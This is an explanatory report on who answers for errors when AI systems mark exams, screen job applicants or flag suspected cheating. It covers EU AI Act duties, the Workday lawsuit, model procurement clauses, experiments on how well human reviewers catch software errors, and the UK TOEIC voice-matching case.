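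The article on human oversight mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. This partly addresses Elish's concern, because the vendor has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to give the overseer real authority. It does less to address Green's, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still miss a wrong mark, and the article does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

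A deployer also takes on all of the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. An exam board that marked essays with an ordinary chatbot could therefore have to test and document the chatbot as if it had built it, without being able to see how it worked. The same might apply to a school that used one to mark coursework.

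Under the Act, someone who is significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system has the right to have the deployer explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant would ask the university, which would have to get the information it needed from the vendor.

The candidate's position on compensation is much worse. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but none of this goes to the candidate, and the Act does not entitle her to payment for a lost place. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, but they cover harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data.

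### What applies now

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed their start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators explained in its preamble that both the technical standards providers need and the national bodies that would check compliance were late.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments also clarify a grace period for older systems. Broadly, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, though one intended for public authorities must eventually comply. It is debatable whether a scoring engine that its vendor rebuilds every summer from new human marks would count as changed.

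Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, so a proctoring tool that claimed to detect nervousness would be hard to defend. Providers and deployers have also had a duty since then concerning their staff's understanding of AI. Under the amending law, they must take measures to support this understanding but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, candidates in the EU rely mainly on data protection law, including its restrictions on solely automated decisions.

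The amendments also affect who will be able to question a vendor. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, the European Commission's AI Office will supervise a system if one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The exceptions do not include education or employment. The Office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to explain its system, and act on complaints. A national authority will normally supervise a firm that builds a marking engine on someone else's model. In either case, the vendor would face the kind of forum that Bovens describes, which it seldom does when it deals only with customers.

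### *Mobley v. Workday*

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so applicants who want to hold a vendor responsible have to use older laws. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers had rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He claimed the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

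Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers decided whom to hire, much as SCHUFA had said of its credit scores. But American discrimination laws also apply to an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for northern California, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. If Mobley's account was right, employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which they would traditionally do themselves. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants but has no part in choosing them. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

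In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

The agent theory suits the fourth view because it lets an applicant pursue the vendor without excusing the employer. Its reach depends on how much the employer has delegated. A publisher that sells an aptitude test for a company's own psychologists to score and interpret probably faces little risk under it. A vendor that runs the test and rejects everyone below a cut-off is much closer to the situation Mobley alleges. Many products fall between the two, such as those that give recruiters a ranked list.

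The theory could also give vendors that want to avoid looking like agents a reason to insist that a recruiter approve every rejection, even if she has no time to read the applications. She would then take the blame for the software's mistakes. Discrimination law helps only applicants whose rejection is connected to a characteristic such as race, age or disability, so someone who is rejected because the software misread her answers at random has no claim under it.

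### What a contract can require

A buyer that wants more from its vendor than the law requires has to put it in the contract. *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts* (Rupp, 2026) contains model clauses for American states that hire companies to run their school tests. Rupp, who works for the Center for Assessment, offers the clauses as guidance because he is not a lawyer. He developed some of the text with an AI tool and states that he retains full responsibility for it.

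Under the disclosure clauses, the vendor would at least once a year give the state a list of every AI component, including those from other companies, and describe what each one does. It could keep its code and training data private, but it would have to describe the kinds of data it used, the factors that most influence scores, and the system's known weaknesses. It would also have to be able to explain an individual score or security flag where technically feasible. The bus company's psychologist could have used much of this information when deciding whether to trust the software's paragraph about the driver.

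The vendor would validate each component against preset criteria before using it in a live test, and would compare results across groups of pupils. If it found a disparity above an agreed limit, it would have to notify the state within a fixed number of days and propose a remedy, which might mean switching the system off. Rupp leaves the number of days blank and lets the parties agree on the limit, so a state that copied the clause without considering either would gain little from it.

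The clauses on human review would prohibit using AI recommendations as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision, and would require the vendor to log what the software proposed and what the reviewer did in response. Two of these clauses would also protect reviewers. The vendor would have to study how often reviewers override the software, and change their training or procedures if they rely on it too much. The vendor also could not penalise staff merely for reasonable, documented disagreement with the software. The reviewer with 200 essays a day would benefit from both clauses, although she would still need more time.

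A state that adopted all of Rupp's clauses might end up with a contradictory contract. One clause prohibits any AI output from triggering a high-stakes action on its own, while another has the vendor write rules for when software marks an answer without a person. In Texas, the engine's marks can affect whether a pupil reaches the expected level, so the contract would have to specify whether marking an answer counts as a high-stakes action. Rupp advises states to check their drafts for such conflicts.

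The vendor would also need written approval before making a "foundational" change that materially affects scoring, such as new training data or a new type of model. It would keep a record of every version and be ready to restore an earlier one. Deciding which changes are foundational can be difficult. Cambium's rebuilding of its scoring models after the 2024 Texas test is a borderline case. If the new human marks count as new training data, a state might have only days to approve the change, so it would be better to agree in advance on how the rebuilt models must perform. A vendor that relies on another company's language model has less control, because that company may change or withdraw the model. Rupp would require a contingency plan for this.

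Rupp's clause would require the vendor to notify the state in writing, by a set deadline, of any problem that may affect scores. The notice would give the problem's extent, the suspected causes and any temporary measures. For an appeal, the vendor would supply the version of the model that marked the answer, a record of whether the answer went to a person, and a summary of the model's behaviour. The clause would have entitled the Massachusetts education department to a suspected cause for the wrong essay scores of 2025, though the department may have had one anyway. It would not have obliged the department to tell parents.

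The model language also deals with part of the problem of many hands. A vendor would have to hold its AI suppliers to equally protective terms on data, security and privacy, and would be responsible if a supplier broke those terms. The state could then pursue the one company it has a contract with. But Rupp's clauses are mainly about duties and information. None is an indemnity (a promise to cover the buyer's losses), so a state would still need a lawyer to settle who pays for rescoring or a family's legal claim.

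### When the contract is silent

Suppose a vendor updates a marking engine without telling the exam board, and the new version scores 3,000 essays two marks too low. The board has to re-mark the essays, correct the certificates and explain the error to its regulator. If the contract covers changes and errors, the board can demand the logs and a return to the old version.

If the contract does not cover this, the board has to do the same work with less help. The vendor may treat its logs as a trade secret. The general law often gives the board some claim. In England, for instance, a business that supplies a service must normally use reasonable care and skill. But the board would have to prove that the vendor had been careless, and the vendor would hold the best evidence. Even if the contract does not mention AI, a standard term may cap what the vendor has to pay. The pupils are in a weaker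 position still, because they are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

A gap in a contract does not cancel duties imposed by regulators or the law. Ofqual requires awarding organisations to make sure that their arrangements with suppliers allow them to meet its conditions, so an exam board could hardly use such a gap as a defence. An employer likewise remains subject to discrimination law whatever its vendor has promised.

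A buyer's bargaining power matters as much as the wording of the contract. A state that tests millions of pupils can refuse to sign until the vendor accepts its terms, but a psychologist in private practice or a small firm hiring one clerk usually has to accept the vendor's terms or go without the product. A model clause is of little use to these buyers. The AI Act's duties on providers would help them more, because those duties apply whatever the customer has signed.

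## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

An exam board can pay an examiner to check marks proposed by software, but this helps a pupil with a wrong mark only if the examiner notices the error. The four views depend heavily on how often reviewers do. If reviewers catch most errors, a psychologist can fairly answer for a software-drafted report she has checked, and requiring a person to approve each mark protects candidates. If reviewers miss most errors, the money may be better spent on testing the software, and blaming the reviewer looks like the crumple zone that Elish describes.

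### How a suggested mark misleads

Anchoring can keep an examiner close to a wrong mark even when she reads the essay carefully. Suppose she would give it 14 out of 20 if she saw no other mark, but the software has given it 11. She sees the 11 first, looks for reasons to raise it, and stops at 12 because that seems defensible. A colleague's 11 could have the same effect.

An examiner with automation bias, who trusts the software too readily, might think the essay deserves 14 but still approve the software's mark of 11 because she assumes it detected something she missed. Or she might skim every essay the software has not flagged as doubtful, because she assumes an unflagged mark is right.

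Showing examiners examples of the software's mistakes might reduce automation bias, but it would probably do little about anchoring unless the board also hid the software's mark until examiners had formed their own view.

It can also be hard to say which marks are errors. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compared language models with two human graders on essays marked out of 27, and found that the models' errors were often within the range of human variation. If one grader gives an essay 17 and the other gives it 20, a reviewer who leaves the software's 18 unchanged has not missed an error. Other errors are clear. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, so at least one model's scores must have been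 much too low or much too high.

### An experiment with 1,339 teachers

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) avoided this difficulty by using work with an obvious right mark. They published their plan, then surveyed 1,339 teachers across Greece online. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise in her own subject, with five answers, a list showing which were right and which were wrong, and a mark of 5 out of 10.

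The researchers randomly told the teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always 5, but they randomly varied the pupil's answers to make it too harsh or too generous. It was too harsh for a pupil with four right answers, who deserved 8, and too generous for a pupil with one, who deserved 2. The teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved.

To measure how well she had corrected the error, the researchers calculated a "grading fairness gap", which ignores whether her mark was too high or too low:

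Fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

If the pupil had four right answers and the teacher raised the mark from 5 to 7, the gap would be |7 − 8| = 1. The gap would be 3 if she left the mark at 5 and 0 if she gave 8.

| The 5 out of 10 was | Average gap when teachers thought a colleague gave it | Average gap when teachers thought AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
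| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as age, experience, subject and county, the gap was 0.30 larger (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22 per cent of 1.38. The simple averages in the table differ by only 0.20 (about 14 per cent), so the 22 per cent figure depends partly on the adjustment.

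An average difference of 0.30 is modest on a ten-point scale. The same difference would arise if ten more teachers in every hundred left the whole three-point error in place instead of correcting it. But an exam board that marks hundreds of thousands of essays would be right to worry about that, especially if its software consistently marked too low.

When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, however, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks remains possible. A separate analysis that combined both versions found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

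The size of the gaps is more troubling than the difference between the labels. The teachers could see which answers were right, so a teacher who ignored the suggested 5 and counted the right answers would have had a gap of zero. On average, they corrected a little over half of the harsh error when they thought a colleague had made it, and a little under half when they thought AI had. They corrected less of the generous error, about two-fifths at most. This looks like anchoring, but the experiment cannot confirm it because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers may have been unwilling to give a pupil 2 out of 10, whatever mark they saw first.

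### Why teachers left harsh marks alone

After marking, the teachers rated the source of the 5 on qualities such as ability and responsibility. For harsh marks, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73 per cent of the AI label's effect, and perceived responsibility for about 47 per cent. These shares total more than 100 per cent because the two perceptions overlap. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou explains that people see strictness as a sign of competence but don't give lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

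Teachers who thought of the grading software as accountable tended to leave more of its error uncorrected, although software cannot be held accountable for a mark. A reviewer who believes that responsibility lies elsewhere has less reason to check carefully.

Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that this account of the teachers' motives is tentative. The teachers rated the source after choosing a mark, so some may have given ratings that justified their choice. The researchers also report that teachers on average considered the AI less able than a colleague, even when the mark was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

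The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. An exam board should therefore not assume that its most technically confident examiners will be the best reviewers. General scepticism about AI does not seem to protect much against the label's effect either, since the teachers surveyed were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

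The experiment has several other limits. Each teacher marked one invented exercise in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, and no real pupil's mark depended on the answer. The AI was only a label, whereas examiners come to know a real marking engine's record. The list of right and wrong answers made the task much easier than marking an essay. Real examiners also get tired and work against deadlines, which the researchers say might make them rely more on the software or think more independently. Every mistake was three marks, so the results don't show how teachers would treat a one-mark error near a pass mark.

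### Other professionals

Medical research also gives little reason to think that expertise is enough to catch a system's errors. DHInsights reports experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues in which an AI system misclassified fictitious patients' sensitivity to a treatment. Doctors continued to judge the treatment by these classifications even after seeing results that contradicted them. They appeared no better at spotting the errors than the lay people in an earlier study. The bus company's psychologist had similar evidence against the software's paragraph, but her licence would not have guaranteed that she gave that evidence enough weight.

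Professionals do not always defer to software. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A reviewer who gave a marking engine's scores too little weight would catch some of its errors but would also replace good marks with worse ones.

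### What the Michigan teaching assistants changed

The Greek survey isolates one bias but involves no software. The best evidence on people working with a real system on real essays comes from a trial at the University of Michigan. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The program used GPT-4o to judge whether an essay met each criterion in a detailed rubric. One criterion required students to explain that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. The teaching assistants saw the program's judgement beside the essay, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and could reverse it with a click.

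The assistants kept 88.7 per cent of the program's judgements and reversed 11.3 per cent. *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, from the University of Michigan's press office, gives the second figure as 12 per cent and presents it as evidence that human oversight is important. The figure shows that the assistants were not approving everything, but not how many of the program's errors they caught.

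Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 marks, of which 100 are wrong. Each changes 100 marks, so both have an override rate of 10 per cent.

| | Wrong marks she corrects | Right marks she spoils | Wrong marks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Careless reviewer | 20 | 80 | 160 |

The careless reviewer leaves the pupils worse off than if nobody had checked. A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since the software may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. An organisation needs to know what share of the software's wrong marks a reviewer corrects and what share of its right marks she leaves alone. It can't calculate either share until somebody has established the right marks independently of her and the software. The study of overrides in Rupp's model contract would be much more useful if it included these two figures.

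Lu and colleagues collected some of the necessary evidence for another purpose. An expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 essays against the rubrics, and the program agreed with the expert on 84.6 per cent of 2,100 judgements. If the expert was right and the essays the assistants reviewed were similar, the program made about 154 errors in every 1,000 judgements. The assistants reversed about 113 in every 1,000. Even if every reversal was correct, about 41 errors would remain, and more if some reversals were mistakes. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of essays and a single expert can be wrong.

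The number of reversals also fell sharply during the course. Assistants reversed more than four judgements per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which made the program more accurate. Less careful reviewing would also produce a drop. The assistants could not have grown complacent from using the program on the first assignment, because the researchers swapped the groups, and those who used it on the second assignment had worked without it on the first. But with only 11 assistants, the second group may happen to have been more trusting of the program.

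In interviews, the assistants said that they made their own judgements before checking the program's. They found it easy to correct the program when it was too strict, but harder to notice when it had wrongly accepted that an essay met a criterion. The teachers in the Greek experiment also left larger errors in place when marks were too generous, whoever they thought had given them, although the AI label weakened their correction of harsh marks. Both studies suggest that reviewers are more likely to let undeserved credit stand than unduly harsh marking. Undeserved credit matters more to the other pupils competing for a place than to the pupil who receives it.

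Assistants who used the program gave more consistent scores than those who worked without it. The program may have helped them apply the rubric the same way, or they may all have stayed close to its suggestions, in which case their scores would agree even where the suggestions were wrong.

The trial does support having AI and people write feedback together. Students who received this feedback improved their essays more, by roughly the equivalent of moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile. However, a language model scored the revised essays, and the students did no better than others on a later test that people marked. The assistants spent about as long on each essay with the program as without it.

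### Checking takes the time that AI was meant to save

British colleges and universities encountered the same problem in a pilot run by Jisc, a non-profit that supports them with digital technology. The pilot began in 2025 and was due to last a year. Knowledgespeak, a trade publication, reports that 38 institutions took part. They tried specialist marking tools and general chatbots, on the condition that a person oversaw any marking or feedback.

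Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes two difficulties. One is "unintentional steering", in which AI feedback influences teachers who are supposed to be reviewing it critically. The other is that teachers may skim the work and the feedback and click "next". Jisc gathered these observations in a pilot, through discussion sessions, forms and interviews, and did not count errors. The pilot therefore shows that people who use these tools recognise the risks, but not how often these problems affect pupils' marks.

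Jisc attributes the hasty checking more to the purpose of the tools than to laziness. Institutions adopt them to reduce workload, but thorough review uses up the time saved. Williamson warned of the same problem in exam marking.

Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, suggested in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that the benefit may be richer and faster feedback for the same effort, rather than time saved. The Michigan results fit this well. Better feedback is a good reason for a university to use AI when commenting on drafts, but an exam board mostly needs marks, so better comments would not justify the cost of its software.

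### Ways to arrange the check

The cheapest arrangement is to show the examiner the software's mark and ask her to confirm or change it. This arrangement is also the most prone to anchoring and automation bias. The Greek teachers had to work this way, and they left much of the error uncorrected even though they had more help than most examiners would get. Until better evidence appears, an exam board should not treat this kind of check as its main safeguard.

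An examiner can instead mark the essay before seeing the software's mark. If the board records her first mark, it can also see how often she changes it and whether she moves it towards the software's. But this saves no work on the first reading, and she then has to compare the two marks.

Jisc recommends a lighter version, which it calls dual marking. The teacher notes the work's overall effectiveness and a few points that stand out, and the software analyses whether the work meets the marking criteria. She then reads the AI's feedback and gives the software her comments for a second draft of it. This saves time because the teacher does not assess every criterion herself, but it also limits the protection, because the software's assessment is the first one she sees on any criterion she has not considered.

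Graide, one of the tools in the pilot, suggests comments based on those a teacher has already given to similar work, without using a language model. The teacher then checks whether the suggestions reflect her earlier judgements. This should make her more consistent, but if she misunderstood the mark scheme at the start, the tool would repeat her mistake and she might well approve it.

In independent parallel marking, software checks examiners' marks instead of suggesting them, so examiners never see a software mark that they could anchor on. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* also found this approach promising. But the senior examiner who resolves large differences could still defer to the software, so she should see both marks without being told which is the software's. Even then, nobody would recheck an essay that the examiner and the software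 had both marked too low.

Research on double marking by people suggests that a second marker may improve accuracy only modestly. The *Review of double marking research*, which covers studies from the 1940s to 2014, reports that older studies gave strong evidence that two markers were more reliable than one, but the few recent ones found only a slight improvement. The review expresses doubt that this would justify the extra cost. Software could make the second mark much cheaper, which might make it worthwhile.

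Hiding the first mark may be just as important when AI does the checking. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests language models by showing them a random score presented as a genuine earlier one, and concludes that such scores make the models' judgements less independent. If a board used AI to check its examiners, the software would need to mark each script without access to the examiner's mark.

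Planting errors could give the board the evidence that Green wants for any of these arrangements, especially if it mixed them into the ordinary workload. Senior examiners would first agree on the right marks for a set of essays. The board would then give some of the essays marks that were clearly too high or too low, and give the rest the right marks. It would count how many wrong marks the reviewers corrected and how many right marks they wrongly changed. It would have to keep the planted marks out of real pupils' results.

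The test needs enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers corrected 30 of 50 errors, the estimate would be 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 74 per cent. If they corrected 240 of 400, the range would narrow to about 55 to 65 per cent. The errors should also be rare among the marks the reviewers see. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every third essay will stay alert, but she may catch a much smaller share of mistakes when only one essay in fifty contains one.

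A board would also need to test the software itself whenever the vendor changed it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one upgrade shifted scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale. Re-marking the same 20 essays with each version revealed four of the five shifts. This test requires little marking and does not depend on a tired examiner noticing that marks have become harsher. Williamson also recommends monitoring how well people and AI work together, not just separately.

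### An experiment that would settle the matter

Two registered trials should fill some of the gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos planned to give about 1,500 teachers either no suggestion, an AI grade, or an AI grade with a short explanation. Some of the suggested grades would be right and others wrong, so the trial could show how much the suggestions change teachers' marks and whether an explanation helps teachers tell which suggestions are right.

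The other trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, uses real pupils' handwritten work and a planned sample of 3,000 teachers. A third mark without AI, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have a trained assistant that is either fair or systematically harsh. The researchers also vary the pupil's name on the work to test whether AI reduces or increases bias related to it. The registry lists no results for either trial. Both are online surveys, so neither can show what happens to a reviewer's attention after weeks of marking.

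A more decisive experiment would follow working examiners through several weeks of their normal workload. Researchers would assign them at random to one of four groups:

- examiners who mark without any suggestion
- examiners who check a mark and know that it came from AI
- examiners who check the same mark but believe that it came from a colleague
- examiners who mark first and then see the AI's mark.

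Most of the suggested marks would be right. A few in every hundred would be too harsh or too generous, by one to several marks. A panel of senior examiners who had not seen any of these marks would decide what each essay deserved. The researchers would then count the errors each group failed to correct or introduced, and the minutes it spent per essay.

Comparing examiners who saw no suggested mark with those who checked a mark labelled as a colleague's would measure anchoring. Comparing the second group with examiners who checked the same marks labelled as the AI's would measure any extra deference to AI. The scripts should be copies of ones the board has already marked, so that no pupil's result depends on the experiment.

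If examiners who checked the AI's marks corrected nearly all the large errors in half the usual time, a board would have good reason to let software propose marks and people confirm them. If only examiners who marked before seeing the AI's mark did well, human judgement would protect pupils but save the board little or nothing, and software would be more useful as a second marker. If even those examiners moved towards the AI's wrong marks, a board would have to rely mainly on testing the software and supervising the system, however many people signed off on the results.

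## Who answers when software raises a suspicion of cheating

A pupil may lose a grade if an examiner approves a wrong mark, but a candidate falsely found to have cheated can lose the whole result and, if her visa depended on it, her right to stay in the country. In 2014 the British government began cancelling visas after voice-matching software and people who checked its matches by ear had linked tens of thousands of English tests to fraud. Tribunals were still hearing appeals in 2025.

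### From a flag to a penalty

An accusation of cheating normally goes through five steps. Software or an invigilator detects something odd, and a person examines it and decides whether there is a case. The organisation then tells the candidate what it suspects, and the candidate replies in writing or at a hearing. Finally, somebody decides whether the candidate cheated and what the penalty should be, from a warning to a cancelled result. Duolingo's proctors carry out the second step when they compare a candidate's essay with the text it seems to copy.

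Human confirmation matters because most flags can be false even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose 10,000 people take a test at home while software monitors them through their webcams, and 100 of them cheat. The software flags 90 per cent of the cheats, or 90 people. It also flags 5 per cent of the honest candidates, or 495 people, perhaps because they look away from the screen to think.

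Share of flags that are right = cheats flagged ÷ (cheats flagged + honest candidates flagged)

The share of flags that are correct is 90 ÷ (90 + 495), or about 15 per cent. There are so many honest candidates that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the cheats do. Suppose that human reviewers uphold 90 per cent of the correct flags and dismiss 80 per cent of the false ones.

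| | 1 in 100 cheats | 1 in 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Honest candidates flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 95% |
| Cheats confirmed by reviewers | 81 | 4,050 |
| Honest candidates confirmed by reviewers | 99 | 50 |
| Share of confirmed cases that are right | 45% | 99% |

Even though these reviewers are good, more than half the people they confirm as cheats are innocent when cheating is rare. To judge a proctoring product, an exam board therefore needs a rough idea of how common cheating is as well as how accurate the product is. It also needs a way for candidates to supply evidence that the reviewers did not have.

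In December 2023, Ofqual warned against using AI as the only remote invigilator because it considered human involvement the best way, for the time being, to make sure that work was authentic and to detect malpractice. It promised to keep this position under review. The calculation supports Ofqual's caution, but human involvement protects the candidate only if the person can see what happened. An invigilator who sees only "looked away 14 times" can do little except pass on the software's flag, while one who watches the recording may notice that the candidate kept turning towards a crying baby.

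### The voice checks on 66,000 English tests

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, accepted several tests as proof of English for visas, including the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC). ETS, the American testing organisation, ran the TOEIC in Britain through a subsidiary, ETS Global, which relied on outside test centres. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage from two of these centres. It showed proxies taking the speaking test for candidates and invigilators reading out the answers to multiple-choice questions.

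The Home Office asked ETS to review the tests taken since 2011. A professional proxy takes the test many times under different names, so ETS used software to look for the same voice on several candidates' recordings. The fullest account of what followed is *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending.

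| Stage | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Taken in the UK and overseas, 2011 to 2014 | 66,471 |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 |
| Confirmed by two human listeners | 33,735 |
| Doubted by at least one listener | 24,729 |

ETS declared 33,663 of the British results "invalid", meaning that it had found clear evidence of a proxy. It classed another 22,476 as "questionable" and cleared only 2,222. The questionable group included people who had taken the test at a suspect session but whose voices had not conclusively matched another recording. The Home Office's instructions to caseworkers, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), explain that a proxy who appeared only once in a batch could escape the voice check.

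Both listeners had to agree before a match counted, and they rejected 42 per cent of the software's matches, so they did not simply approve whatever it proposed. But as with the Michigan teaching assistants' reversals, this figure does not show how many of the remaining matches were wrong.

According to a later witness statement from ETS, the company already had 19 staff with experience of checking voices and brought in about 70 more from other parts of the business. The newcomers attended a training event and worked alongside an experienced colleague, and ETS dropped a few who did not reach the required standard. With two judgements on each of 58,464 tests, the listeners had nearly 117,000 to make, or about 1,300 each if they shared the work equally.

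The two listeners worked independently of each other, but both knew that the software had already matched the voices, which left them open to anchoring. They also worked for ETS, which had a stake in the outcome because the government had placed it under criminal investigation, according to a report by the APPG on TOEIC, a group of MPs and peers. ETS had reason to appear thorough, although it also had reason to play down the fraud. It could have tested the listeners by planting pairs of recordings known to come from different people, but it did not.

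After the listeners had finished, ETS looked at the pattern of results at each test centre and reclassified some results to fit it. The Home Office could not tell the auditors how many were changed. ETS's lists contain 462 more invalid tests than the listeners had confirmed, so several hundred people may have been recorded as cheats because of where they took the test, even though the listeners had not confirmed that they cheated.

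### How many of the accused were innocent

In June 2014, five Home Office officials went to the United States to see how the checks worked and listen to a few recordings. None of them had expertise in voice recognition. The department then acted on ETS's lists for two years before commissioning its own expert.

In 2015 an expert for the National Union of Students suggested that the software might misjudge 1 to 20 per cent of recordings and the human checkers up to 30 per cent, which could mean as many as 2,000 false accusations. Multiplying the two highest figures gives 6 per cent, and 6 per cent of the invalid tests is about 2,000. But this calculation assumes that the software and the listeners make unrelated mistakes. If a crackling recording made two different people sound alike to both the software and the listeners, more errors would get through. The expert had heard only a few recordings,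 and half of those were below the minimum quality for voice analysis.

In 2016, the Home Office's expert put the proportion of innocent people at very substantially less than 1 per cent, which the department took to mean fewer than 350. He started from a pilot on another ETS test, the TOEFL, in which the software's error rate was 2 per cent. He reasoned that the listeners must have removed most of the errors, because they applied strict criteria, could consider more features of speech than the software, and had rejected 42 per cent of its matches.

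The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because listeners who rejected 42 per cent of the matches at random would have left the proportion of false ones unchanged. His estimate therefore depends on the listeners having been accurate, which nobody had measured. He had more information than the students' expert, but neither had access to many recordings or knew which software ETS had used.

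The test scores provide better evidence of mass cheating. About 92 per cent of the invalid speaking tests had scores typical of fluent speakers, and nearly half had scores typical of highly fluent ones. Scores of people ETS cleared followed the usual bell-shaped curve. At three Manchester colleges controlled by one criminal group, candidates took 2,039 tests in a year, and ETS cleared none of them. The group charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180, and a court convicted seven people.

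Cheating was so common in the TOEIC case that most of the flags were probably correct, which puts it closer to the right-hand column of the first table than the left. But a national figure is weak evidence about a candidate at a centre where most people took the test honestly, and the auditors found results that were hard to explain by the use of proxies. For example, 100 of the invalid speaking tests had scores below the level required for study in the UK, although a paid proxy should have done better. The Home Office replied that some visas needed only a low score. It had not investigated these results or, as far as the auditors could see, looked for people whom ETS had wrongly accused.

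### A penalty before a hearing

The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results wherever it could confirm their identity, refused their pending applications and told them to leave the country immediately. It did not let them retake the test because it assumed that all of them had cheated. Some learned of the accusation from their college. People with questionable results could keep an existing visa and had to pass a new test and an interview only if they wanted to extend it.

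The penalty therefore came with the notice and before any hearing, the reverse of the usual order. Some students could appeal only after leaving Britain. The Court of Appeal considered this adequate in July 2015, but in December 2017 the courts ruled that appeals from abroad did not sufficiently protect people's rights, because a fair hearing had to include spoken evidence from the student.

An honest student would ask to hear the recording. At first ETS did not release any recordings, and it told one student that it had destroyed his data after two years. Later it supplied short clips, but without the data that would have shown when and where the recordings were made. Some students heard a stranger's voice, which could mean either that a proxy had taken the test or that someone had attached the wrong file to the student's name.

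The listeners could judge whether two recordings had the same speaker, but not whether either recording belonged to the person whose name was on it. Matching recordings to names depended on records kept by ETS and by test centres, and some of those centres were criminal enterprises. In July 2016, experts for both sides agreed that they could not be completely confident in ETS's data without the original time, date and location stamps. Like the students, the Home Office did not have the access it needed to check ETS's assessments.

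Other evidence was also of limited use to the accused. One student received a letter saying he had taken the test in Leicester, but his bank records put him in London that day. Officials told him this did not prove his innocence, because he could still have sent a proxy. Their answer is logically correct, but it means that a mistake in the accusation did not weaken it.

### What the tribunals decided

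In the TOEIC cases, the Home Office has to meet two burdens of proof. It first has to produce enough evidence to require an answer from the student. It then has to persuade the judge that, given her answer, she probably cheated.

In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, decided that the department had met the first burden but not the second. The general evidence about ETS's checks had "multiple frailties", and the two students had given convincing accounts. In a judicial review the following January, the department's representatives conceded that neither the voice checks nor the expert's report was enough to prove that a particular person had cheated.

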